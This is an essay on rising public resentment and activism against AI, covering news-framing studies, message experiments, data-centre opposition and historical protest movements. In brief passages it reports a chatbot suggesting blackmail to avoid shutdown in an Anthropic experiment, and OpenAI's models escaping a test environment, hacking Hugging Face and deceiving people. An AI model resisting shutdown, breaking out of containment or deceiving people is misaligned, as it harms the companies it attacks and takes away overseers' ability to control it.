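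Many larger studies count only topics or harms, so they miss what matters most here, which is whom an article blames. Suppose two newspapers report that a company has replaced half its bookkeepers with AI. One blames the owners and quotes a senator who wants to tax AI companies, while the other treats AI as unstoppable and recommends retraining. The first article encourages resentment of AI elites and the second doesn't, but a count of topics would record both as stories about jobs.

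### Extinction, jobs and corporate power in the news

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) made one of the broadest counts of AI harms in news coverage. They collected 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used an OpenAI model to summarise the harms in them. The model found at least one harm in 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these harms by hand and compared their answers with the model's. The model alone sorted the rest.

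| Harm | Share of the 16,312 articles | Number of the 1,060 harms sorted by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs, finance and the economy | 25.3% | 140 |
| Privacy | 13.6% | 72 |
| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% | 37 |
| Extinction or the collapse of civilisation | 7.2% | 38 |
| Environment | 1.9% | 18 |
| Concentration of power | Not reported | 22 |

Articles about economic harm outnumbered those about extinction by more than three to one. The figure for extinction is probably a little too high, because about a quarter of the harms that the model labelled existential in the test sample belonged in other categories.

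Concentration of power, the category closest to elite resentment, was rarer still. The model detected only about six of the 22 examples the researchers found by hand, so they left the category out of the main results. They also gave each harm a single label, so a story about executives getting rich by sacking people could have counted as economic, and the data would not have recorded its anger at the executives.

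These counts go out of date quickly. The environment had only a tiny share in them, but within two years fights over data centres, partly about water, had become the clearest case of Americans acting on their dislike of AI.

Right-leaning outlets mentioned extinction in 9.1% of their articles about harm, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same team, found a similar contrast in American news. In its examples, right-leaning outlets covering the safety of AI systems wrote about AI wiping out humankind, while left-leaning outlets wrote about unreliable chatbots with safeguards that were easy to break. By September 2026, though, liberals were more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity. Either the coverage had changed by then or people weren't taking their views from it.

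More recently, *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) analysed 6,006 articles published from January to June 2026 in 45 countries and territories. It was produced for CARMA, which measures media coverage for businesses. The share of coverage that was optimistic had fallen to 47%, from 57% in 2025. Among objections to AI, general ethical concerns made up 32%, job losses 13% and monopoly power 9%. Extinction wasn't a separate category. Corporate power seems more prominent here than in the older study, but the methods differ too much to establish a trend. The articles also predate the summer's break-ins and the warnings of September 2026.

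Opinion didn't follow the coverage closely. While the news became less optimistic, the share of people in CARMA's international survey who trusted AI rose from 26% to 30%. Sanchis suggests that people increasingly judge AI by using it.

#### Industry promotion and its side effects

Much news about AI has started with the companies selling it. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a 2018 study of British news in which nearly 60% of articles concerned the industry's products or announcements, and a third of sources came from the industry. In early 2026, chief executives still made up almost half of the commentators in CARMA's sample. Vicsek and colleagues found that articles were more positive when only an AI tool's developers or vendors discussed it.

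This publicity may also feed resentment of AI elites by making a few of them familiar to the public. In the 12,000 articles from 2025 that CARMA counted for *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, Sam Altman had 33% of the coverage of AI leaders and Elon Musk had 27%. A worker who loses a job to AI has probably heard of both men, but may never learn who designed the software.

#### Is American news unusually hostile to AI?

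English-language news portrayed AI as more dangerous after ChatGPT launched. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), two coders classified 400 sentences that mentioned danger. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before the launch and about two-thirds of those from after it. Most of the increase came from sentences about specific, everyday abuses such as fraud rather than extinction.

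North American coverage is gloomier than coverage elsewhere, but that may have little to do with AI. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used AI models to extract the morals of 8,924 stories about AI from 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Words such as "greed", "exploitation" and "risk" were more typical of the North American morals, and "progress" and "cooperation" were less typical. "Greed" and "exploitation" sound like resentment of AI elites, but the comparison shows only that these words were more common in North America than elsewhere, so they may still have been rare there.

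The researchers then compared these stories with 4,000 others that their search had picked up but weren't mainly about AI. They estimated that a North American story had a 33% chance of being negative if it was about AI and 41% if it wasn't. In the other regions, the chance for AI stories was 13% to 15%. North American stories about AI were also 15 percentage points more likely than those from other regions to carry a cautionary moral, but the gap shrank to five points once the researchers allowed for their more negative tone. So American journalists may have made readers wary of AI largely by covering it as they cover other subjects.

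#### Blame is the missing count

Few studies separate blame of AI's owners from fear of the technology. Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, come closer than most because they coded whom *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* held responsible for causing and solving AI's ethical problems. The newspapers pointed to society more often than to individuals, but that distinction doesn't show how often they blamed the companies' owners. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* (2025), a thesis on 300 articles from three American newspapers, identified eight frames, including work, misinformation and the environment, but none that was mainly about the owners' power.

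Journalists' language makes these frames harder to count. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) summarises a warning by the scholars Johnson and Verdicchio that people debating AI's risks can confuse the autonomy of machines with that of the humans behind them. A headline such as "AI to replace 10,000 workers" doesn't name the employer who made the decision. So although existing counts show that economic harm gets far more coverage than extinction, they can't show whether journalists encourage resentment more than fear.

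### Do extinction stories crowd out other worries?

In 2023, the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. Critics like them suspect that people have limited attention, so worrying about extinction makes them less concerned about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. If they are right, successful campaigns about extinction would weaken the rest of the backlash.

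*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June.

The researchers assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate risks, and the third about its benefits. The control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large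 their impact would be, though not every experiment included every question.

The table shows how people who read about existential risks differed from the control group. The researchers tested many hypotheses, so some differences would probably look significant by chance. Below, "clear" means that an effect was still significant after they adjusted for this.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Clear effect? |
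|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
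| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

Extinction stories raised people's concern about catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The only sign that they might was a lower impact rating in the second experiment, which didn't recur in the larger third one. Whatever they had read, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

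This is good evidence that the two concerns don't have to compete for one person's attention. If Denise read five articles about extinction, she would probably still worry just as much about her invoicing job. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay sympathetic to fears of extinction, concludes that the claim that one worry distracts from the other "simply is not true". That goes too far, because institutions have limited attention. A legislative committee with time for one hearing has to choose a subject, even if every member cares about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

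The experiments also didn't test resentment of AI elites. The immediate harms they covered included bias, misinformation and job losses, so the results don't show whether reading about extinction makes people angrier at the owners of AI companies.

They also don't show which concern makes people act. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants about supporting and signing a petition for responsible AI development, but they don't report the answers in their article. Trippenbach and colleagues came closer to that question by testing campaign messages, though they too measured what people found compelling rather than what people did.

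### A longer argument at Harvard

A longer argument might affect people more than five headlines, which take only a minute or two to read. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions afterwards. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the anonymous answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event.

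The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies were largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change because people chose from ranges and the median moved up by only one range. The average rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 kept them the same.

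Of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, but ten people are far too few to show what experts in general would do. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

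The respondents had chosen to attend an evening discussion of a book with an alarming title. In a 2023 national poll, 70% of voters agreed with the same statement about priorities, but only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in a 2024 survey. There was no comparison group, and people answered straight after the discussion, when they may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. Soares also helped write up the results. The survey therefore suggests that a long argument can persuade interested newcomers, at least in the short term, but it didn't measure whether they would act on their views.

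### When a warning sounds like an advertisement

Denise would probably have stayed at home, because she thinks talk of extinction is advertising. Many journalists share her suspicion. After Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was too dangerous for the public, Nolan (2026), in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise—and it's starting to turn violent*, called fear "pretty effective marketing". Nolan conceded that the fear might be justified in that case, but struggled to name another consumer product whose makers had warned so consistently that it might destroy civilisation. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Jasmine Sun for 80,000 Hours, said people outside the industry often hear its talk of doom as hype.

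Klonick's point that alarming claims can help sell a product makes the suspicion plausible. But Sun told Qureshi that "doomer" is an insult in much of Silicon Valley, especially among start-ups and their investors, so predicting doom would be an odd way to impress them. She added that this is less true at the leading AI companies, where many employees have such fears themselves. A warning can also be sincere and still help sell the product.

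An executive's warning that AI might kill everyone hurts the company politically whether or not readers believe it. Readers who think it is a lie see a company frightening people for money, and those who believe it see a company risking people's lives for money. The warning can therefore feed resentment of AI's owners even among people who don't expect extinction.

That doesn't necessarily help people who want a ban. Someone who thinks the companies made up the danger has no reason to support a moratorium on superintelligence. Denise could get angrier at Sam Altman every time he mentioned extinction without becoming any more likely to support the ban Walt wants.

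Suspicion of the companies can also spread to campaigners who take no money from them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The Philadelphia Inquirer in *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* that safety advocates aren't raising the alarm to help AI companies. But he also saw a real risk of many being "too cozy" with the companies and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much.

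People may be more likely to believe a warning about AI from someone who isn't selling it. In CARMA's survey, academics were the most trusted source of information about AI, and chief executives were among the least trusted.

### Paying creators to carry the warning

For about a decade, wealthy donors who feared extinction mostly paid for research and for efforts to persuade elite institutions. Safety groups have since begun paying popular video creators to reach the general public. ControlAI's own YouTube videos from 2025 and early 2026 had received just over 8,000 views in total by April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. One paid collaboration with a creator drew 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science channel SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million.

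The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects about AI safety and, according to its application form, plans to spend $100,000 a month. Another programme, the Frame Fellowship, supports experienced creators for eight weeks if they devote 60% of their videos to AI's effects on society, which can include automation at work as well as catastrophe. One fellow, Janet Oganah, mostly discusses AI in relation to jobs, so money from people worried about extinction can also spread concern about everyday harms.

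Framing can affect how many people watch a video about AI. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. The video then reached 10 million views.

View counts don't show whether viewers believed a video's message, and many may have clicked because of the murder. Paying for videos also lets the AI industry accuse its critics of marketing in turn. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, blames the "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of the technology.

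Creators sponsored by ControlAI don't always believe its message. Hank Green, whose SciShow episode it sponsored, said he took several views of AI seriously but leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

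## What moves people from worry to action

Safety groups that sponsor videos can count views, but they also need to know how many viewers take action. Researchers have tried to find out by showing people different messages about AI and recording what they say or do next. It is useful to compare the results with what people do outside experiments, where marches about extinction have been small while crowds have turned up to oppose data centres.

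### A trial with a real petition

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran the most direct test so far of what moves people to act. Its funding proposal on the website Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, described a "mobilization gap". In repeated polls, most people said they worried about AI, yet there were no mass demonstrations and few people joined campaign groups. The lab planned to tell people about different harms, such as job losses, surveillance, AI warfare and extinction, and to record both what they said they would do and what they did.

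The lab ran the resulting randomised trial in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. It preregistered the trial, which means it recorded the planned analysis before collecting any data. After people had read about harms from AI, the lab measured how willing they were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the technology founder's essay, gives some of the scores on a 100-point index. The table compares them with results from the American test by Trippenbach and colleagues, which asked people what messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

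| Harm | Social Change Lab, Britain, 2026 | Trippenbach and colleagues, United States, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 100 | Not tested |
| Jobs | 58 | Strongest |
| Children | No reported score | Second |
| Relationships | 38 | Not tested |
| Weapons of mass destruction | No reported score | Modest |
| Mental health | No reported score | Weak |
| Inequality | No reported score | Weak |
| Extinction | 14 | Weakest |

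Extinction came last in both countries, so its low ranking is unlikely to be the result of one badly written message. Which harm ranks first is less certain, because that depends on which harms the researchers test. Jobs might not have come first in the United States if Trippenbach and colleagues had also tested messages about water and electricity.

The scores of 100 and 14 may also exaggerate the difference between the two messages. The essay doesn't explain how the lab calculated its index, but a top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab measured every harm against the most effective one. Suppose 25% of people would sign a petition without reading a message, 32% would sign after reading about the environment, and 26% would sign after reading about extinction. The gains would be seven points and one point, so an index of gains would give scores of 100 and 14, even though the two messages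 differ by only six percentage points. If the trial had eight groups, as the lab had planned, each contained about 430 people, and a six-point difference would be barely distinguishable from chance.

More than a quarter of the participants, at least 867 people, signed a real petition for AI regulation. Only about 2% of ControlAI's subscribers act when it emails them, although they presumably care more. The participants were probably more likely to act because the lab asked them to sign while they were already taking part in a study about AI. The total doesn't show which harms persuaded people to sign.

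The trial is further evidence that the most common worry isn't always the one that gets people to act. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a 2025 survey of five countries in which slightly more people were concerned about AI's effect on relationships (60%) than on jobs (57%). But in the British trial, jobs scored 20 points higher than relationships.

#### Anger predicted action

According to the founder's essay, anger was the only emotion that predicted whether people would act. People were also more likely to act on harms happening now, and on behalf of others, especially those they felt responsible for.

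This seems to suggest that resentment of elites, a form of anger, moves people to act more than fear of extinction does. But environmental harms motivated people most, so much of the anger may have been about water or pollution. People can also be angry about extinction, as Jacob Coxon was when he accused companies of gambling with everyone's lives. And anger may not have caused the action, because people who readily sign petitions may also get angry more quickly. If anger did cause it, the recent rise in the share of Americans who feel angry about AI may matter more than the larger number who feel worried.

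None of the four reported scores covers anger at AI companies or their owners, and neither do the examples in the lab's proposal. So the scores can't show whether resentment of AI elites would motivate more people than extinction or job losses.

The rest of the results warrant caution. Social Change Lab's founder used to work with the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and its funders have included the Climate Emergency Fund, so some readers may question a result that puts the environment first. Preregistration limits how much the researchers' sympathies could have affected the analysis, but those sympathies could still have affected which harms they chose and how they described them. The lab also seems to have expected anger to matter, since it had already called anger the most obvious ingredient of a movement in an essay for Waging Nonviolence (2025).

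The founder's essay sometimes misreports other people's research. It credits Trippenbach and colleagues with the idea that motivating stories need a hero and a victim, but the barrier they described was that people struggle to relate an AI takeover to their own lives. It also says that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, but Trippenbach and colleagues describe it as steady at around 60%. Its summary of the British trial could contain similar mistakes.

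### People misjudge what will move them

The American test has a different weakness, because it relied on people's predictions about which messages would make them act. A field experiment on climate change suggests such predictions can be badly wrong. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* reports that people told researchers a gentle, polite climate message would motivate them. When the researchers tested Facebook advertisements on 350,000 people, urgent messages that told people what to do worked better, especially with pictures of damage close to home.

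The comparison with AI is loose, since clicking on an advertisement takes even less effort than signing a petition. But it suggests that people may be wrong when they say extinction messages wouldn't move them. Campaigners who warn of extinction already sound urgent and tell people to write to their representatives. They have more trouble showing pictures of damage on people's own streets, because the damage hasn't happened.

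News can also change what people respond to. During Social Change Lab's study, participants' written answers showed a surge of anger about child safety in the week when a scandal peaked over people using Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, to make fake nude images. The study also took place several months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so its low score for extinction may be out of date.

### Testing the message after Hugging Face

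Engagious, a message-testing firm, happened to be testing messages about catastrophic risk while the Hugging Face story was still unfolding. It ran dial tests with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in late July 2026, and held a second round in August. In these tests, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen, which shows which parts of a script win them over. The firm summarised the results in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

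The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. By August the full story of the break-in had come out, and Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of what the models had done. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that both conservatives and liberals, who had earlier dismissed catastrophic risks as conjecture, now found them plausible.

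The script that worked best with all the groups had four parts:

1. **Present problems:** lost jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy.
2. **An emerging problem:** OpenAI's models escaping their test environment, hacking another company and deceiving people.
3. **Future problems:** people using AI to cause a catastrophe or control others, and AI threatening humans by itself.
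4. **Government action:** six policies, including tests of AI systems by the Department of Energy, compulsory reporting of incidents, a "kill switch", and more say for citizens over data centres.

This sequence supports the advice to begin with harms that people already care about. Engagious expected this approach to work but didn't expect to need a real incident to connect present problems to future ones. Walt, the retired pharmacist, could do the same with Denise by starting with her invoicing job and then telling her about the break-in. She might then listen to what he says about extinction, which would sound to her like an advertisement if he began with it.

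Participants in the first round supported all six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so campaigners may not need the frightening part of the script to win approval for them. That part might still make people care more about the policies. But the tests measured reactions to a script and didn't require anyone to write a letter or attend a meeting.

Support also depended on how the script described regulation. Conservatives grudgingly accepted specific rules but distrusted "more regulation" in general. Liberals liked the specific rules, though some expected companies to ignore them or officials to enforce them badly. Some conservative men worried that American rules would not restrain China. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement, which PauseAI also wants.

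The evidence is weaker than Engagious's confident summary suggests. The firm doesn't say who paid for the research or how many people took part. If each round had four groups of the usual eight to twelve people, there were fewer than a hundred participants. The firm also changed several things between the rounds. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. It also acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped the second script.

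Participants also heard an optimistic script about AI curing diseases and tutoring children, and found many of its claims hard to believe. But the firm was looking for the best case for safety rules, and the AI industry would probably have written a stronger optimistic script.

Like the reported scores from the British trial, these tests provide little evidence about elite resentment. The script criticised companies for neglecting safety but didn't attack their owners' wealth. Two other tests addressed resentment more directly, but their results seem to conflict. Messages about inequality did poorly with Trippenbach's participants, while Blue Rose Research found that populist videos about AI increased support for Democrats. The results may differ because "inequality" sounds abstract, whereas a populist video can feature a named billionaire and a promise to protect people from him. The tests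 also measured different outcomes, and a person can decide to vote for a Democrat without becoming more likely to sign a petition about AI.

### Who is most likely to act

Campaigners don't need a message that moves everyone if they can find the people who are already inclined to act. The Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, tried to identify them in June 2025 by surveying about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. The analysis had five steps:

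1. People answered 15 questions by placing themselves on a scale between two opposing statements.
2. The analysts combined answers that tended to go together into a smaller number of scales, using a method called principal component analysis. The first three scales captured 49% of the variation in people's answers.
3. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which assumes that the public is a blend of overlapping groups. Its formula is p(x) = Σ πₖN(x | μₖ, Σₖ). Here p(x) is how likely a person is to have the position x on the scales, πₖ is the size of group k as a share of the public, and N is a bell curve centred on that group's average position, μₖ. The second Σₖ describes how widely the group's members are spread.
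4. They chose 20 groups, using a measure that rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for being complicated.
5. They assigned each person to the most probable group, then picked out five groups that were both more worried about AI, or more exposed to it at work, and more inclined to take civic action.

The five groups together represent roughly 100 million people, according to the founder's essay. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend focusing on two of them, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites" and the "World Guardians".

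The Tech-Positive Urbanites number about 20 million. They are well educated, use AI heavily and protest much more often than other people in their countries. Most have mid-level office jobs, often technical ones, and they are twice as likely as the average person to think AI could soon do almost all of their work. In a focus group, one member from Illinois complained that rich people and "tech bros" saw only "dollar signs" and wanted to put AI into everything.

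The World Guardians, about 31 million people, tend to be older, richer and socially progressive. They vote and sign petitions, and they worry less about their own jobs than about climate change, AI in warfare and the next generation. They distrust AI developers, and 60% of them think AI is regulated too little, a higher share than in any other group.

These descriptions suggest that people can use AI and still resent its owners, as the Tech-Positive Urbanites do. Trippenbach and colleagues found that people on lower incomes were more worried about AI's effects, but the World Guardians are fairly rich and the Tech-Positive Urbanites are highly educated. This could be a problem for any movement based on resentment, because the people with most reason to resent AI billionaires may not be the ones who protest.

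The groups are less distinct than their names imply. Someone with a 35% chance of belonging to one group and a 30% chance of belonging to another counts only as a member of the first. With about 10,000 people divided among 20 groups, the average group had around 500 members across five countries. Seismic selected the five groups partly because they were inclined to act, so we would expect their members to sign petitions. The survey shows where campaigners might look for supporters, but not whether a message about AI would persuade them to act.

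### Marches and planning meetings

Outside experiments, Americans have done far more about data centres than street protesters anywhere have done about extinction. In the essay, the founder attributes this difference to the messages, and says that London's 300 marchers and the crowds at town meetings show the British trial's findings "written in behaviour". But people have taken several kinds of action on each issue, and the comparison depends on which kind is considered.

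| | Extinction | Data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | More than 200,000 on ControlAI's open statement | More than 1,800 on one petition in a small Pennsylvania town |
| Turnout | About 300 at PauseAI's London march in February 2026, its largest at that point | Enough to move some town meetings outdoors |
| Organisation | PauseAI groups in more than 15 countries | More than 800 groups in 49 American states |
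| Results | 125 British politicians signed a statement about the risk | At least 75 projects blocked or delayed in early 2026; four council members voted out in Festus, Missouri |

Warnings about extinction can attract support. ControlAI's *Sign our open statement* opens by warning that AI threatens human extinction and calls for binding government rules to prevent dangerous AI models. More than 200,000 people have signed it, over a hundred times as many as signed the Pennsylvania petition.

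This is consistent with the British trial. A message that persuades one person in a thousand will collect 200,000 signatures if 200 million people see it. ControlAI can look for those people anywhere on the internet, while the organisers in Pennsylvania had to persuade a large part of one town. A message that persuades only a small share of people can therefore be worthwhile for a campaign that mainly needs signatures. It is less useful for holding meetings in person, because supporters scattered across several countries can't easily gather.

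Opposition to data centres has also grown quickly. According to the founder's essay, the number of local groups more than doubled in the first three months of 2026. Opponents stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025, or about $39 billion a quarter. They blocked or delayed $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than three times that average. These totals overstate how much opponents have stopped for good, since they include delayed projects that companies may still build.

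The contrast between the two causes may reflect how easy it is to act on each, rather than people caring more about their power bills than their lives. A planning meeting is close to home, neighbours will be there, and opponents have a reasonable chance of winning. Similar conditions brought sympathisers to the Dutch march against cruise missiles. Even for people terrified of superintelligence, a march against it offers few of these advantages, and psychological barriers such as avoiding thoughts of death make recruitment harder still.

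Data-centre campaigns can also include people who fear extinction. If a company planned a data centre near Walt's house in Arizona, he could go to the council meeting because he thought the building would help train a dangerous system. He would probably talk about water there, since the council can't do much about superintelligence. Anyone counting the crowd would then include him among the opponents of data centres without knowing his reason for coming.

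Winning local fights doesn't automatically create a wider movement. Social Change Lab's essay for Waging Nonviolence described earlier protests against AI as disparate and local. One example was the reaction after Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man whom facial recognition software had misidentified. The essay says activists rallied around his case and forced cities such as San Francisco to ban the technology. But San Francisco passed its ban in 2019, before the arrest, so his case can't have caused it.

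Researchers at the lab still think a broad movement is worth building. In a report quoted by Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, they argue that social movements suit an issue that changes quickly and affects many parts of life. Transformer also cites an Ada Lovelace Institute survey in which 72% of the British public said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, though very few of those people have marched for such laws so far.

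### What data-centre opponents are angry about

Opposition to data centres is the strongest case for thinking that resentment of AI elites has already moved people to act, but that case depends on how much of the opposition is about AI's owners. According to the founder's essay, residents object not only to water use, power bills and noise but also to spoilt landscapes and to planning decisions that make distant shareholders richer at the residents' expense.

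One way to separate these motives is to ask what would satisfy each opponent:

- **Someone worried about bills, water or noise** should accept a data centre that pays for its own electricity, uses little water and stands far from any house. This person is reacting to everyday harms.
- **Someone who resents the profits** might accept the building if the town received a fair share of them.
- **Someone who resents the lack of consent** would want a local vote, and might accept losing it.
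- **Someone who rejects AI itself** would accept none of these offers.

Resentment of elites applies to the second and third of these people, but the best evidence suggests that the first is the most common. After the November elections, writers who disagreed about how to describe the vote agreed that the anger over data centres came mainly from household bills. In Clearer Thinking's study, conservatives tended to worry less than liberals about AI causing inequality, yet most Republicans oppose having a data centre nearby. Many of them must have reasons other than a dislike of inequality.

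Resentment still matters because it makes companies' promises harder to believe, which may prevent a company from settling a complaint that it otherwise could. The wish for consent also seems to cross party lines, since conservatives and liberals in the Engagious tests both supported giving citizens more say over data centres.

A dispute in New Mexico shows how the motives can mix. In Doña Ana County, residents received flyers promising hundreds of millions of dollars in investment and well-paid careers if they approved Project Jupiter, a $165 billion data centre. Daisy Maldonado, who had never run for office, campaigned against the project with Bernie Sanders's support and won her primary in June. A resident who voted for her might have agreed with Sanders about oligarchs, worried about water in the desert, or disbelieved the flyers.

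Data-centre campaigns can show, at most, that resentment of elites helps people act when they also have a local harm to fight, not that it would be enough without one.

### Votes and private refusals

People who have no data centre to oppose can still act on their worries by voting, though they may choose different parties. *UK AI Compass*, a report on a British survey, says that the governing Labour Party has lost more than half of the voters who put it in power, and that those leaving are the most worried about AI. According to the report, those who have given up on the political system tend to move to Reform UK, on the right, while those who think it can be repaired tend to move to the Greens, on the left. The report acknowledges that AI doesn't fully explain this shift. People who are unhappy with the government may be gloomier about everything, including AI. But if anger about AI does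 help to move votes, it may strengthen both parties, even though they agree on little else.

Others act by using AI less, without joining or voting for anything. In June 2026, RAi UK, a research programme on responsible AI, and King's College London surveyed 2,055 British adults about why people limit or reject AI tools (RAi UK, 2026). People were becoming more cautious but still recognised that the tools could be useful. Those who limit their use mostly worry about privacy and security, which are everyday harms. An AI company may notice that these people use its products less, but it won't necessarily learn why, and their MPs may never hear about it.

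## What earlier movements against companies and technologies suggest

Earlier movements are a better guide than experiments to whether a movement will last ten years or change the law, because an experiment can only record short-term actions such as signing a petition. The five cases below cover most current grievances about AI. The Luddites and the American farmers of the late nineteenth century resented powerful owners, while campaigners against nuclear power and nuclear weapons feared a catastrophe. Campaigns over food in the United States and genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe combined worries about health with distrust of companies. The table lists the campaigns against nuclear power and nuclear weapons separately because they had different opponents and different results.

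| Movement | Grievance | Whom people blamed | Who joined | What made it grow | What followed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites, England, 1811–17 | Machines that employers used to cut wages and make shoddy goods | Textile employers | Skilled textile workers | Dear food and lost export markets | Death penalty for breaking frames; some concessions on wages | Six years, without a law to protect their trades |
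| Grangers and Populists, US, 1870s–1896 | High freight rates, monopoly and debt | Railways, trusts and banks | Farmers, with merchants as allies | The financial panic of 1873 and falling crop prices | Interstate Commerce Act, 1887; Sherman Act, 1890 | Nearly 20 years to the first federal law |
| Food campaigners, US, 1879–1906 | Adulterated and mislabelled food | Food processors, meat packers and medicine makers | Chemists, women's clubs, doctors, farmers and rival firms | Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* | Food and Drugs Act and Meat Inspection Act, 1906 | 27 years, but about four months after the novel |
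| Opponents of nuclear power, US, 1970s–80s | Accidents, radiation and spoilt landscapes | Electricity companies and regulators | Local residents and environmentalists | Distrust of experts, then Three Mile Island | A new regulator in 1974; many cancelled reactors | About a decade |
| Opponents of nuclear weapons, US, 1980s | The danger of nuclear war | The American and Soviet governments | Peace groups, churches and unions | The arms build-up | No freeze, but later treaties to cut weapons | Seven years to the first such treaty |
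| Opponents of GM crops, Europe, from 1996 | Possible harm to health and nature; corporate control of food | Monsanto and regulators | Environmentalists, small farmers and shoppers | "Mad cow" disease and unlabelled American soya | A halt to new approvals, labelling rules and national bans | About two years to the halt |

### The Luddites' quarrel with their employers

Many of the original Luddites worked with machines every day, though people now use the word for anyone who dislikes technology. *Writings of the Luddites* (Binfield, 2004) describes skilled textile workers in the English Midlands and North who objected to how employers used particular machines. Nottinghamshire's framework knitters, who made stockings on hand-powered frames, complained that employers were using wide frames to make cheap material, which they cut up and sewed into shoddy stockings. They also objected to employers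 hiring people who hadn't finished the seven-year apprenticeship required by law. In Yorkshire, croppers trimmed woollen cloth with shears weighing 40 or 50 pounds, and their employers were bringing in trimming frames that required much less skill.

These workers had few peaceful ways to press their case. Hardly any could vote, trade unions were illegal, and the workshops were too scattered for a large strike. Knitters had petitioned Parliament in 1778 to regulate their trade, without success. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". In December 1811, nine months after workers smashed the first frames, knitters and employers did negotiate in public, partly through the Nottingham newspapers, but the talks failed.

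Binfield doesn't think machines were the main cause of the workers' distress. The government's restrictions on trade with Napoleon's France had closed foreign markets, and food was expensive. Machines were the easiest target to reach. This complicates Frey's argument that people judge a machine by its effect on their incomes, because machines were only one of several pressures on the Luddites' incomes. Data centres may be a similar target today, since residents can stop a building more easily than lower the cost of living.

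In March 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the government sent about 13,000 troops. The following January it hanged 17 men at York, three of them for murdering a mill owner, according to History Revealed's *Your guide to the Luddite movement*. Binfield attributes the movement's end to spies and soldiers, the lifting of the trade restrictions, cheaper food, and some concessions on wages and the use of machines. He also agrees with historians who see the Luddites as an important step towards British trade unions, though the unions came too late to help the croppers.

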